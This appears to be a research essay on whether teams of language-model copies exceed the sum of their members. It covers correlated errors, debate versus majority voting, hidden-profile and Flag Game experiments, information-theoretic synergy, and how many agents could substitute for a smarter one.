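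Training seems to improve teams. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained models on the results of their own collaboration, and the groups improved by 14.9% on average over 15 tasks. But each model also improved by 8.0% when working alone, and the group gain was measured against the untrained group, not against a single trained model with the same compute as the group.

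OpenAI has trained some of its models alongside other agents, but it published no single-agent run on Navier–Stokes. The closest figures for a recent OpenAI model come from Ord's analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one to reach the same performance. With the same number of tokens, the single agent would therefore have done better. To show that training alongside other agents changes this, researchers would have to compare a trained team with an equally well-trained single agent, since training that makes a model better in a team may also make it better on its own.

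## Why might copies of one model add less than different minds?

Training copies of a model to cooperate doesn't make them any different from one another. Genewein and colleagues name two main sources of collective intelligence in human organisations. One is parallel work, which gets round the limits on what one person can read, remember and do. The other is diversity, because a group of specialists can achieve things that a uniform group can't. Copies of one model can clearly work in parallel. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether copies that differ only in their prompts and contexts can also benefit from diversity.

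They add that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial. A "lawyer" agent and an "engineer" agent may be the same general model with different instructions, so much of these groups' advantage may come just from working in parallel.

Running more copies of a model doesn't protect against mistakes that every copy makes. If the model misunderstands a clause in a contract, a thousand copies may misunderstand it in the same way.

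### What independent voters can do

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), as stated in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

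If each of n voters is right 60% of the time, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. This gives 75% for 11 voters and 98% for 101.

Real groups break the independence assumption more often than any other. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors all base their votes on one body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors will not help. Copies of a model that read the same documents share both their evidence and the training that determines how they interpret it.

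### How much correlation costs

Statisticians measure how far errors coincide with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters are always wrong together. If v is the variance of one vote, the average of n votes has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

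| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand copies are worth about 3.3 independent voters, and further copies add almost nothing.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) explains that the effective number alone doesn't determine how often the majority will be right. Suppose two very large groups are answering yes-or-no questions. In both, each member is right 65% of the time and the correlation is about 0.27.

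- In the first group, everyone copies one member's vote on a random 27% of the questions and votes independently on the rest. The majority is right about 90% of the time.
- The second group is like the earlier voting example, with members who are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, so its majority scores only 50%.

Copies of a language model are more like the second group. Given the same question and prompt, each copy samples its answer from the same fixed probabilities. Suppose the model answers A 45% of the time, B 35% and C 20%. Among a thousand copies, about 450 will vote for A and 350 for B, so A will win almost every time. If B is right, the group will almost never choose it, even though a single copy would 35% of the time. Without a reliable checker, adding votes only makes the group more likely to choose the model's most common answer.

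*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that when a committee votes to approve or reject a proposal, correlated errors leave some risk of a wrong decision under any rule that uses only the votes, no matter how large the committee is.

Voting can still help when the copies' wrong answers differ. If 30% of the copies find the right answer and the others scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer gets the most votes.

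### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a group of varied problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones, a claim they summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

Hong and Page's evidence included a simulation in which agents search for the highest value among 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value. An agent is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. The agent (12, 4, 13), for example, looks 12 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher. Otherwise it tries 4 points ahead, then 13, and it stops when none of the three leads to a higher point. In a group, each agent continues from where the previous one stopped. There are 6,840 possible agents, and they found that ten chosen at random did better together than the ten best.

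*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 paper by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, reproduced this result and lists the agents from one run, which helps show why the random group won. Three of the ten best agents used the same numbers, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. The ten best agents had only 10 different numbers between them, while a sample group of random agents had 19 of the possible 20. A group gets stuck only where none of its members' numbers leads higher, so the random group, with more numbers to try, got stuck less often.

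Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that one agent is the best, that every agent sometimes gets stuck, that some other agent can always make progress from there, and that many copies of an agent do no better than one. Thompson illustrates the proof by rolling a die to pick agents from six types. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group with all six types, and such a group always finds the best solution. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty agents will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the best type, which sometimes get stuck.

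Thompson objects that this conclusion does little more than restate the assumptions. The theorem also requires an unlimited supply of clones, so it has no bearing on whom a company should hire. Thompson further argues that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity, because groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than typical random groups. This last argument is less convincing because the score compares lists position by position. It treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, even though agents using them check the same three distances.

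*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends Hong and Page against Thompson's mathematical criticisms, which it calls incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity. It accepts, however, that randomness is important to the result. Romaniega (2023) is more critical and argues that Page and the political theorist Hélène Landemore misstated the theorem's assumptions when they applied it.

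The objection about clones is weaker for AI, since an operator can run fifty copies of the best agent. But the theorem still doesn't fit language models well, because fifty copies can do better than one by dividing up work and making different random attempts.

One explanation is that the best problem-solvers tend to resemble one another. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups have the advantage over groups of the best problem-solvers when a problem has many dead ends and many possible search methods. On simpler problems, the experts may as well all use the same method. The evidence from people is mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study in which diversity beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people solved an abstract statistical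 problem.

### A general intelligence of groups?

Other research suggests that how a group's members interact matters more than who they are. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 192 small groups a range of tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in scores. The researchers called it the collective intelligence factor, or c, by analogy with the general factor that psychologists find in individual intelligence tests.

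*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that a group's collective intelligence, c, had a correlation of only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. Groups scored higher when members took more equal turns to speak and were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. The finding about turns would be encouraging for AI agents, because an operator can easily make copies take equal turns.

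Later studies have weakened the finding. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley's team. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor every time, but every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Across studies, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on further tasks, compared with 0.06 for the members' average intelligence. However, the 0.06 figure comes from only five samples, and earlier reviews had put it at about 0.28, which would make average intelligence as good a predictor as c.

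A later analysis by Woolley's team combined 22 of its own studies and again found a single factor, c, but it excluded other researchers' tests. In a 2024 study, Rowe and colleagues tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. These studies tested human groups, whose members always differ to some extent, so even firm evidence for c would not show how well a group of identical members can do.

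### How alike are the models?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| | First ranking | Second ranking |
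|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, grouping better models will protect less against shared errors, although the models will also make fewer errors.

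Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) roughly compares models with people. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted their majority view as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Across this and two similar tests, Kohli estimates that panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 such voters. The comparison may favor people, because their own majority view defined the correct answers.

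Kohli also calculated how well the nine models would have done if their errors had been independent, after allowing for some items being harder than others:

| Test | Best single model | Majority of nine | Majority if independent | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| Sentence relations (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
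| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of the four tests. Even unanimous agreement was an unreliable sign of a correct answer. On the first test, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them, whereas independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern with 15 models. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

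Copies of one model are probably more alike than this. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave the same questions to up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They fitted a formula in which the correlation between answers may fall as the group grows:

ρ(n) = c × n^(−β)

Here c is a constant unrelated to Woolley's factor. If β is zero, the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. On graduate-level science questions with four options, before the copies had seen one another's answers, c was 0.86 and β was zero, so thirty copies had an effective number of about 1.2. A single copy got at most about 30% of these questions right, so the copies can't have agreed mainly because they were right.

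On mathematics problems with numerical answers, β was 0.25 and thirty copies were worth about 4.7. These problems have many more possible wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how alike the copies' answers are on other tasks.

### Do models have the same ideas?

Many tasks have no single right answer, and a group working on them needs varied ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts score 1, and responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

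Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

These scores exaggerate how often the ideas are the same. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two responses to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity.

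Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of responses compared time to a river. This is strong evidence of repetition, but people have made the same comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they make it now.

### What can make copies differ

Operators can vary an agent's prompt wording, role, evidence, tools, or weights. Some of these changes mainly affect style, while others can change which mistakes the copies make.

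Wording seems to matter least. When Kohli rephrased the instructions, reversed the order of the options or made the models choose their words more randomly, the nine models were still worth 2.15 to 2.18 voters. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. All nine models received the same change each time, so giving each copy a different prompt might still help.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried several prompts meant to produce more original metaphors, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. The responses became much more varied by the embedding measures, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

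Giving a copy a role also only changes its prompt, unless the role leads it to do different work. A copy told to be sceptical still has the same information for judging an argument, but one told to run the program and report what happens gains information the others lack. Cursor's reviewers differed in this more useful way, because some saw a worker's whole record and others saw only the result.

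Giving copies different evidence can make them less likely to be wrong at the same time. Suppose five copies read the same report, which is misleading 20% of the time. All five are wrong 20% of the time. If each copy reads a separate report with an independent 20% chance of being misleading, a majority of the copies are wrong only about 6% of the time. Separate reports don't reduce errors that come from the model itself, such as misreading every report of this kind in the same way.

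Separate fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of material, changes the weights, but perhaps not enough to make copies err differently. In one of Kim, Garg and colleagues' rankings, a Llama model that can process images and a related text-only model gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. The image model appears to build on the text-only one, so the additional training left most of the errors in place. Training aimed at giving copies different expertise might do more.

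Using models from different developers helps somewhat. Bertalanič and Fortuna combined three small models and let them discuss their answers. The maximum effective number of agents, however many were used, rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on hard multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on mathematics. But models from different developers can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

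A more varied group also needs a way to choose among its answers. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) models the quality of a group's final answer as

s × (quality of the best answer) + (1 − s) × (average quality)

where s is 1 if the group always picks its best answer and 0 if it picks at random. Suppose a new agent is weaker than the others but approaches problems differently. It raises the quality of the best answer from 80 to 84 and lowers the average from 70 to 67. Adding it improves the result only if s is above 3/7, or about 0.43. In the same paper's experiments on open-ended tasks, a diverse team that chose by majority vote did no better than chance.

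## Have groups of copies been shown to exceed the sum of their members?

Copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, which limits how much a vote among them can help. They might still achieve more by interacting, since they could correct one another's mistakes, combine what each has read or build on one another's results. An experiment shows this gain only if the interacting copies beat the sum-of-members baseline, in which the same copies work separately and the experimenter pools their answers.

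The pooled result is usually a majority vote or, if a program can score the answers, the highest-scoring one. The copies that talk to each other and the copies whose answers are pooled should use about the same number of model calls, because copies that talk usually answer several times. Many experiments instead compare the group only with one copy, or with the average copy.

### Debate against voting

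Experiments on debate come closest to meeting these conditions. In a debate, each copy answers a question, reads the other copies' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. After a few rounds the copies usually vote. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, reported large gains with three copies of an early ChatGPT model:

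| Task | One copy | One copy that reviews its own answer | Vote among copies | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, % correct | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics, % correct | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess, quality of the chosen move | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |

In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one, which a vote over the first answers can't do. But the comparison favoured debate, because each debater answered at least twice and each voter only once. Debate's lead over voting in school mathematics was also about the size of the margin of error.

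In later experiments, the advantage mostly disappeared. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gave seven tests to five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A vote over the copies' first answers scored 76.9% on average, while the best of nine versions of debate scored 73.8% and a single copy scored 72.1%. The ranking was the same with Llama-3.1-8B. Voting also used fewer model calls than debate. In arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had found a large gain from debate, voting scored 99%. Debate in which every copy read every other copy's answers scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

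Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy counts the others' answers as evidence. It works like an urn that holds six balls marked "right" and four marked "wrong". Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back along with another of the same kind. The share of "right" balls goes up or down, but its expected value is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

which is where it started. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. If debate works this way, it can make the copies more confident without making them any more likely to be right.

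In the model, copies count answers without judging the reasoning behind them, but real copies do judge it a little. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found that debaters switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. So debate improves answers on balance, but the same effort might improve them as much without any contact between copies.

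To find out, Ferreira and colleagues compared three copies that debated for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. The table shows average scores (in %) for 23 fairly small open models:

| Task | One copy | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
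| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate and voting differed clearly only on the common-sense questions, where voting did better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the copies had to read one another's answers. In a separate check with mixed teams, nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

Technical faults can easily distort such comparisons. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points. Some transcripts filled the context window, so the copies returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. When the researchers enlarged the windows and repeated the affected runs, the gap almost disappeared.

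Groups of copies fall short partly because their members give in too easily. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model debate hard questions, and compared them with copies that revised their own answers in isolation. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was no more accurate. In some settings, debaters adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. The share of problems that at least one copy answered correctly was up to 32 percentage points higher than the share the group answered correctly.

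A few studies found an advantage for debate even at equal compute. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had to infer attributes that the input only implied. With ten model calls, two agents debating over five rounds scored 87.9%, while a majority vote scored 86.7%. With more agents and only two rounds, debate scored between 85.2% and 86.8%, so the advantage depended on the number of agents and rounds. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

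The debate method in *Remember and Reweight* (2026) beat a vote over the same number of answers on all three models tested. But the method also gave the debaters a memory of past experience and confidence estimates, so the gain may not come from the discussion. When most copies began with the same misconception about economics, all three debate methods in the paper ended below 10% accuracy.

Overall, debate between copies hasn't shown reliable synergy. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that none consistently beat simpler ways of using a single agent. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and stronger ones may be better at telling a good argument from a bad one. Results from Llama 4 Scout, the largest model Ferreira and colleagues tested, are weak evidence for this. When its copies had very different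 personas, debate beat voting by four points on academic questions and two on common-sense ones.

### When each copy sees only part of the evidence

In these debates every copy reads the same question, so each can offer the others only its reasoning. Interaction can help more when the copies know different things.

Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the first candidate's three strengths. The second candidate has four strengths, each known to a different agent. Each agent working alone counts three strengths against one, so the first candidate wins the vote four to zero. If the agents share what they know before voting, they count four strengths against three and choose the second candidate, who is stronger.

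In what psychologists call a hidden profile, a group can identify the best option only by pooling information that is split among its members. Human groups often choose wrongly because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind in which groups of four agents made decisions about hiring, investment and buying property. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin.

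The Mythos 5 result is good evidence of synergy from discussion, because votes cast beforehand should mostly favour the wrong option in a test like this. Anthropic compared the groups with a single agent that had all the facts, rather than with such votes, and this agent was right nearly every time. An operator who could give one agent all the facts would therefore have had no reason to use a group.

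In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) of Harvard and NTT Research studied how larger groups of agents combine scattered evidence. The agents have to identify a flag from a list of 28 countries, but each sees only a small piece of it, typically a sixteenth. In the main version, the computer repeatedly picks one agent to speak and another to listen. The speaker names a country and gives a one-sentence reason. The listener remembers up to eight such messages and still sees its own piece.

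One example is the French flag. Only an agent that sees blue can rule out Peru, whose flag is red and white. A group of four agents didn't have enough decisive evidence between them. A group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

With copies of GPT-4o, the average share of agents that ended with the right country was highest in groups of 16. The way in which groups failed also changed with size:

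| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split between two or more camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The ranges depend on how large a majority counts as agreement. In the remaining runs, the answers were too scattered to form camps.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain the pattern with a simple model. Some pieces point firmly to the right country, some point firmly to a rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents with a firm piece keep their view, and the others copy what they hear. Suppose 29% point firmly to the right country and 16% to the rival. The chance that no agent in a group of four has firm evidence for the right country is 0.71⁴, or about 25%, and such a group can easily agree on a wrong answer. In a group of 16 that chance is below 1%, but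 there is a 94% chance that at least one agent has firm evidence for the rival. Larger groups therefore almost always include agents on both sides who won't change their view.

This explains the splits better than it explains the peak in accuracy. With fixed shares of each kind of evidence, the model produces no peak. It produces one only when the researchers use the evidence measured in each run, but at 32 agents instead of 16.

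The decline in large groups is also less serious than it looks, because an operator who took a majority vote at the end might not see it. If 75 of 128 agents name the right country, the group scores 59%, but the vote would still give the right answer.

The Flag Game only partly meets the test for synergy. Pavlova and Tanaka measure the benefit of contact by comparing the agents' final guesses with their average guess before any contact. A majority vote over those first guesses would be harder to beat, because voting can correct many individual mistakes. The game gives firmer evidence that results depend on how agents use one another's reports. When eight agents saw all the current guesses, the share ending with the right country rose from 54% to 81% as the instructions told them to take others' guesses more seriously. When agents heard from only one other at a time, too much trust spread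 mistakes, and a moderately high level of trust worked best.

### Synergy as information

Another way to look for synergy is to measure how the members' behaviour fits together. Suppose agents A and B each hold a digit, 0 or 1, chosen at random, and a lock opens to the left if the digits match and to the right if they differ. Neither digit alone helps predict which way the lock opens, but the two together determine it. In information theory, each digit alone carries 0 bits about the direction and the pair carries 1 bit.

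Now suppose that both agents instead hold the same note, which reads "left". Each note carries the full bit, and the second adds nothing to the first. Partial information decomposition is a method for separating these cases. It divides what A and B reveal about an outcome into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Either agent alone can provide the redundant part, but the synergistic part is available only from both together. The lock with two digits involves only synergy, and the lock with two identical notes involves only redundancy.

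*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) gives a more familiar example. People have asked language models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance suggests walking, and only someone who considers it together with the purpose of the trip will notice that the car has to be there.

We can measure what A reveals alone, what B reveals alone and what they reveal together, but this gives only three equations for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of redundancy, and they disagree about which is best. A common choice is the smaller of the two amounts that A and B reveal alone. The number of parts also grows so fast with the number of agents that a full calculation is impractical for six or more, so researchers usually study pairs or triples.

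Riedl and Rosas propose calling a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They point out that clones that behave alike can supply only redundant information. Copies of a model therefore have to differ, for example in their instructions or in what they have read, before their behaviour as a group can count as emergent.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the method to a guessing game played by groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1. Each copy names a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The copies can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

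Copies that all react the same way will fail. If the target is 253 and all ten say 25, the sum of 250 is too low. If all ten then say 26, the sum of 260 is too high, and they can alternate like this indefinitely. To reach 253, the copies have to say different numbers, for example with three saying 26 while seven stay at 25.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions:

- With plain instructions, the guesses showed some synergy, but the copies did not settle into a stable joint pattern.
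- With a persona for each copy, including a job, a personality and values, the copies differed in lasting ways. Some regularly guessed higher than others.
- With personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do, the copies took on complementary roles. Only here did the guesses of three copies together reliably help to predict the group's next error.

The signs of synergy are weak in any one group. On one test, about 3.5% of groups showed a significant effect at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The effect became highly significant only when Riedl combined the results of all the groups.

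The instructions changed how the copies coordinated but did not significantly change how often they succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both different roles and a common aim. Larger groups did worse in a preliminary experiment, where each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, going from three members to 15 would cut the odds by almost two-thirds.

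This kind of synergy is different from outperforming the same copies working separately. Riedl says the game isn't meant to show that a team beats one agent. A single agent guessing the number alone could halve the range after every reply. The experiment shows that instructions can turn copies into a coordinated group. Coordination is necessary for synergy in performance but doesn't guarantee it.

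### Agreement among large numbers of copies

Much larger groups of copies can coordinate when they only have to agree. In 2024, De Marzo and colleagues found that copies of capable models could reach consensus in groups of up to 1,000. The options were equally good, so the experiment did not measure accuracy. Copies can also agree on something false, as the smaller groups in the Flag Game often did. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, agreement rose as high as 90.1% while accuracy fell.

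Later work found that the size of a group can change what it agrees on. Flint, Aiello, Pastor-Satorras and Baronchelli (2026) used the "naming game", in which randomly paired agents each pick a word and earn a reward if the words match. Each agent sees only its own recent rounds and doesn't know it belongs to a group. According to NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, groups of the same model doing the same task can reach opposite outcomes purely because one group is larger. A group may exaggerate a preference of its members, develop one they lacked, or settle on the opposite of what each would choose alone. City St George's, the senior author's university, adds that the size at which this happens depends on the model and the decision.

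Such group preferences are emergent in the modest sense, but they aren't necessarily improvements. Testing a group of ten doesn't reliably show what a group of 1,000 will choose.

### Teams of different models

If copies are too alike, an operator could combine different models, but some members will then be weaker than the best model available. Mixture-of-Agents (2024) passes answers from several models to other models that merge them, and it scored higher than the best single model. But Self-MoA (2025), which merges several answers from the best model alone, usually did better than the mixture.

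Newer evidence on short questions also favours strong members over varied ones. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three different models. Debating teams averaged 93.7% when all three models were strong, 87.0% when all were middling and 75.6% when all were weak. Once the researchers controlled for members' strength, teams gained nothing from including more model families.

Mixed teams can still be useful when no strong model is available. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least ten points. In these cases, a vote over nine separate answers, with no discussion, scored 16.4 points above the best member, and debate scored 13.5 points above it. Across all 80 teams, debate scored about one point less than voting. Combining answers from different models helped, but discussion added no further gain.

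Mixing models helped more in the Flag Game. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate alone, but GPT-4o's wrong guesses more often fitted the piece of the flag it had seen. GPT-5.4 was better at reasoning from what others reported to a country that neither model had named. When eight agents could see all the current guesses, mixed teams did better than eight copies of either model. The experiment used only two models, so it can't show how often mixing models helps, but it suggests that variety is more useful when agents have evidence to exchange.

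In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, copies of one model did best on average when they had no personas. Giving them three nearly identical personas lowered scores by 4.2 to 7.3 points on the three harder tests. Very different personas lowered scores less.

### Work too large for one agent

Facts can also be scattered because there are too many for one agent to read. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum and chose where to look. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Copies working separately, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated copies found about three times as many flaws per token.

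Much of this lead comes from where the copies searched. The separate copies were confined to the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core code. The group's members did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which separate copies can't do for one another. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so running both methods would find more than either alone.

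Finding flaws needs little cooperation, because an agent that misses one doesn't damage the others' work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 copies to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, a task that requires parts that fit together. The games were consistently bad. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, so they worked almost independently. The newer Sonnet 5 shared more code and still got most of its changes accepted, which suggests that models are getting better at working together.

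The comparison by Wang and colleagues best meets the test. Teams of ten beat isolated copies on most of the long tasks at equal cost. Together with the hidden-profile results, this is reasonable evidence that groups of copies can exceed the sum of their members when the copies hold different facts, or when a job lasts for hours and they can build on one another's partial results. For short questions that every copy can read in full, a vote has usually done as well as collaboration. The clearest gains come from small groups of four and ten copies.

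## Can more agents stand in for a smarter one?

The clearest gains from cooperation come from groups of ten or fewer, but the case for collective superintelligence depends on thousands or millions of agents. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level agents, each sped up by orders of magnitude. They find it hard to argue that such a group would fall short of superintelligence, and they think the bigger uncertainty is whether computing power can keep growing for long enough.

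Their scenario combines extra speed with extra agents, and the speed is more likely to help. An agent that thinks ten times as fast does ten years of thinking in one year without having to coordinate with anyone, whereas ten agents may interfere with one another's work.

"Human level" also covers a wide range of ability, and Genewein and colleagues use it to mean the level of the median person. A billion people include about a thousand with one-in-a-million talent, who probably make many of the hardest discoveries, but a billion copies of a median agent would include none.

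### The exponent λ

Models of an intelligence explosion have to assume something about what extra researchers add. If L is the number of researchers, human or AI, most of these models make the speed of research proportional to

L^λ

This is the same "stepping on toes" exponent that Ord put at 0.5 to 0.7 for small swarms. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or run out of separate things to do.

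Modellers choose quite different values of λ. Naam, a futurist and novelist who criticises these models, points out that λ is 1 in the illustrative model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, because twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 3/4 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The highest value that Naam reports comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in which doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, but the paper counts gains in skill and speed as growth of the effective workforce, so the figure doesn't reflect only the effect of adding researchers.

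The choice matters enormously for large groups:

| λ | 100 times as many researchers | A million times as many | A billion times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Chan and colleagues, according to Naam) | 570 times the output | 190 million | 2.6 trillion |
| 1 (Forethought) | 100 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0.75 (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 32 | 32,000 | 5.6 million |
| 0.5 (low end of Ord's range) | 10 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
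| 0.2 (for illustration) | 2.5 | 16 | 63 |

History doesn't settle which value is right. In the model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, technology improves in the long run at the rate

g = λ × (growth of research effort) / β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 then gives growth of 1.4% a year, and a λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4 gives 1.3%. The two pairs fit the past almost equally well. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a millionfold, progress would at first speed up a millionfold under the first pair and 32,000-fold under the second.

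We can use λ to estimate how many agents it would take to meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence on one problem. The agents must do what 30,000 experts do, in a tenth of the time. Suppose each agent is as good as one of the experts, works at the same speed and coordinates equally well. The number needed is

30,000 × 10^(1/λ)

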